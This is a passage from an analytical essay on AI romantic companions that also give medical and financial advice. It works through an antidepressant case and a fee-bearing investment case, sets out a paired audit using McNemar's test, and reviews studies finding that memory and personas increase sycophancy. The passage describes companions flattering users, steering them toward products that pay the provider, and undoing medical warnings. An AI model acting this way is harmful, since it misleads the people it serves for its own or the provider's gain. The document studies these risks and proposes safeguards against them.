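Stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, and her depression may return weeks later. Doctors usually reduce the dose in stages. Loss of interest in sex is a common side effect, and her doctor may be able to help by changing the drug or the dose. A good answer would take her complaint seriously, tell her not to stop tonight and encourage her to contact her prescriber.

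A romantic companion is badly placed to say this. She credits it with her recovery, so to disagree it would have to turn down a compliment. A provider that sells erotic role-play may also gain if she stops the tablets and her interest in sex returns. This conflict of interest exists even though no drug company or clinic is paying for the advice.

Under separation, the companion would warn her not to stop suddenly, explain that it shouldn't advise her on the rest, and connect her to a medical tool or a pharmacist. Even a strict rule should allow the warning, because if the companion only refused, she might stop that night. The medical tool, though, may have no information about her last two years.

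Under a duty of loyalty, the companion could answer the whole question if the provider had checked that it didn't agree with users just to please them. But if tests showed that the romantic character gave worse medical answers and the provider couldn't fix this, the companion would have to hand the question over, as the other view also requires.

The expert friend would use what it knows about her, and might remind her that she stopped the tablets last March and was hardly sleeping by April. A new medical tool couldn't do this, and the reminder might persuade her to ring her doctor when a general warning wouldn't. But the companion would have to remember the episode correctly and bring it up even though she plainly wanted a different answer.

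Under all three approaches, the first step should be to tell her not to stop tonight. The approaches differ on who should explain the rest and how much of her history that adviser should have. Separation looks safest for a romantic companion, provided the medical tool has the information about last March.

### Where to put $40,000

Now suppose a man who has inherited $40,000 asks his companion where to put it. The provider earns a fee if he chooses one particular fund, which charges 1.5% a year. A similar fund charges 0.2%. If both grow by 5% a year before fees, and the fee simply reduces the growth rate, he will have these amounts after 20 years:

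| Fund | Calculation | Value after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charges 1.5% | $40,000 × 1.035²⁰ | about $79,600 |
| Charges 0.2% | $40,000 × 1.048²⁰ | about $102,200 |

The more expensive fund leaves him about $22,600 worse off, which is more than half of what he started with. He could easily miss this, because the difference in the first year is only about $520. To match the cheaper one, the expensive fund would have to grow 1.3 percentage points faster every year.

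A good adviser would first ask about his debts, his emergency savings and when he will need the money. If he owes $10,000 on a credit card at 20% interest, he should almost certainly pay that off before buying either fund. The provider would earn less from that advice, and nothing if he had no money left to invest.

Separation would send him to a finance tool. If the same provider runs the tool and earns the same fee, he could still lose the $22,600. He might trust the tool less than his companion and so compare other funds, but that is a weak protection.

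A strict loyalty rule would forbid the fee. A weaker one would let the companion recommend the fund if it disclosed both the payment and the expected difference of $22,600. The strict rule is safer because labels did little to change people's choices in the experiment with sponsored books, and the user loses nothing if the provider gives up its fee.

An expert friend might remember that he hopes to buy a flat in two years, warn him that shares may fall before then, and suggest a savings account. This advice could be worth more to him than the choice between the funds. But a provider that wanted to sell the expensive fund could use the same memory to work out which pitch would persuade him, so the case for the expert friend depends on removing the fee first.

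### Testing the same questions twice

A provider or auditor could test whether a companion's persona and memories make its advice worse. They would put the same 200 questions to the model twice, once on its own and once with the persona and a user's history. Graders would mark each answer right or wrong, ideally after someone had removed any endearments that gave away which version wrote it. Suppose these are the results:

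| | Right with persona and history | Wrong with persona and history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right without them | 166 | 18 |
| Wrong without them | 6 | 10 |

The plain version makes 16 errors and the companion 28, so the error rate rises from 8% to 14%. Both versions get the same 10 questions wrong, so the comparison depends on the 24 questions that only one version gets wrong. If the persona and history made no difference, each of these 24 errors would be equally likely to come from either version.

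McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, measures how far the split is from even:

(18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6.0

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. An exact calculation shows that a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the companion gives worse answers to questions like these, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in the error rate is about 1 to 11 percentage points.

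The test doesn't show whether the persona or the history caused the answers to change. The auditor would need two more versions, one with only the persona and one with only the history. Models can also answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so running the plain version twice and comparing the answers would show how many change anyway.

Asking each of the 200 questions five times would help, but the 1,000 answers wouldn't be equivalent to answers to 1,000 independent questions. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a study of sycophancy in medical diagnosis, had the same problem because each case appeared in many conversations. It therefore also estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole cases, and its main differences held up.

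An overall result can also hide opposite effects. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to compare medical models with and without a one-sentence persona, such as an emergency doctor or nurse. These personas raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on emergency cases and often lowered it by about 10 on primary care cases, so the effects largely cancelled out in the overall average. An auditor should therefore report results separately for questions about medicines, symptoms, loans and investments, and may need more than 200 questions to do so.

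Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. The 18 new mistakes might be trivial and the six that disappeared dangerous, or the other way round, so graders should also rate the harm each answer could do. The test should include some questions whose answers depend on the user's history, such as whether a man who drinks every night can take a sleeping tablet. Otherwise it would not measure the main benefit of an adviser who knows the user.

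A single question also puts little pressure on the model. Kelley and Riedl had one AI argue with another for ten rounds, and the defending model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent drew on personal experience. The woman with the antidepressant might well keep arguing, so the test should include some longer conversations.

The biggest gap is that the comparison can miss bias caused by the provider's fee. If the fee affects both versions, both may recommend the expensive fund, and the comparison will show no difference. To find this bias, the auditor would also need to run the test with and without the fee.

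Existing tests of boundaries don't fully cover the double role. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) checks how well assistants maintain both personal and professional boundaries, but its questions are generated under instructions to avoid mixing the two, even though users of companion assistants mix them all the time.

### What separation costs in practice

Some users will ask for advice outside the space set aside for it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) announced a health area with its own memories. The area could use context from a person's other chats, but health information never flowed back into them. When someone raised a health question elsewhere, ChatGPT would suggest moving the conversation there.

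By July, OpenAI had let ChatGPT use connected medical records in any conversation, not only in the separate health area. ChatGPT asks for permission first by default, but users can choose to always allow access. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access to the health area had taken place outside it. OpenAI had created the area mainly for privacy, so this wasn't a test of keeping friend and adviser apart. But if most people won't change screens to get better-informed answers, they probably won't do it to get advice away from a companion they like.

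Users can get round a restriction in other ways too. The woman could ask what would happen if a character in a story stopped taking her tablets, or she could ask another app. A provider can prevent some of these workarounds, but strict filters will also block harmless conversations about illness.

Abrupt changes of tone are another drawback. If a companion has called a user darling for two years and suddenly starts to sound like a leaflet, she may think she has done something wrong, or that her question is more alarming than it is. The companion could soften the change by explaining it beforehand and staying kind while it hands over. But a very smooth handover may make her feel she is still talking to her partner, which defeats part of the purpose.

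The loss of history is the hardest drawback to avoid, because the memories that make advice safer can also make a model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 students. They then asked five models about ten quarrels in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be at fault, and counted the replies that said this person was not at fault.

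That share rose by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini when the models had a memory profile drawn from a student's conversations. It rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points when they had the full conversations instead. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in either case. The prompt that supplied the profile also included an instruction to personalise replies, which may explain much of the difference.

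Other studies link memory to sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy in models with memory systems than in models that read the earlier chats, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. In *OP-Bench* (2026), researchers told models to act as the user's friend, and adding memory made the models' language more deferential and agreeable.

One possible design would have a separate model give the advice, using only the relevant facts. When the woman asks about her tablets, the app could list her medicines, doses, alcohol use and last year's attempt to stop, and ask her to check the list. A plain model with no persona would then read it and answer in a clearly marked panel within the same chat. That model wouldn't see the two years of affectionate messages between her and the companion.

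The list is itself a kind of extracted memory, so it could also cause some of the sycophancy. Leaving out her opinions and any instruction to personalise might help. The provider could check by asking the plain model the 200 questions with and without such a list.

A general assistant could instead separate the roles by keeping the advice and limiting the closeness. The parents and experts in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) preferred this for young people, accepting advice and coping suggestions from an AI but objecting to emotional attachment. Adults with nobody else to talk to might find limits on closeness harder to accept than a ban on medical advice.

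Separation can also fail after the handover. The woman might read the panel's warning and then ask her companion what it thinks. If the companion replies that she knows her own body best, it has undone the advice without giving any medical information. A test of this design should therefore include the companion's next few replies after the panel's answer.
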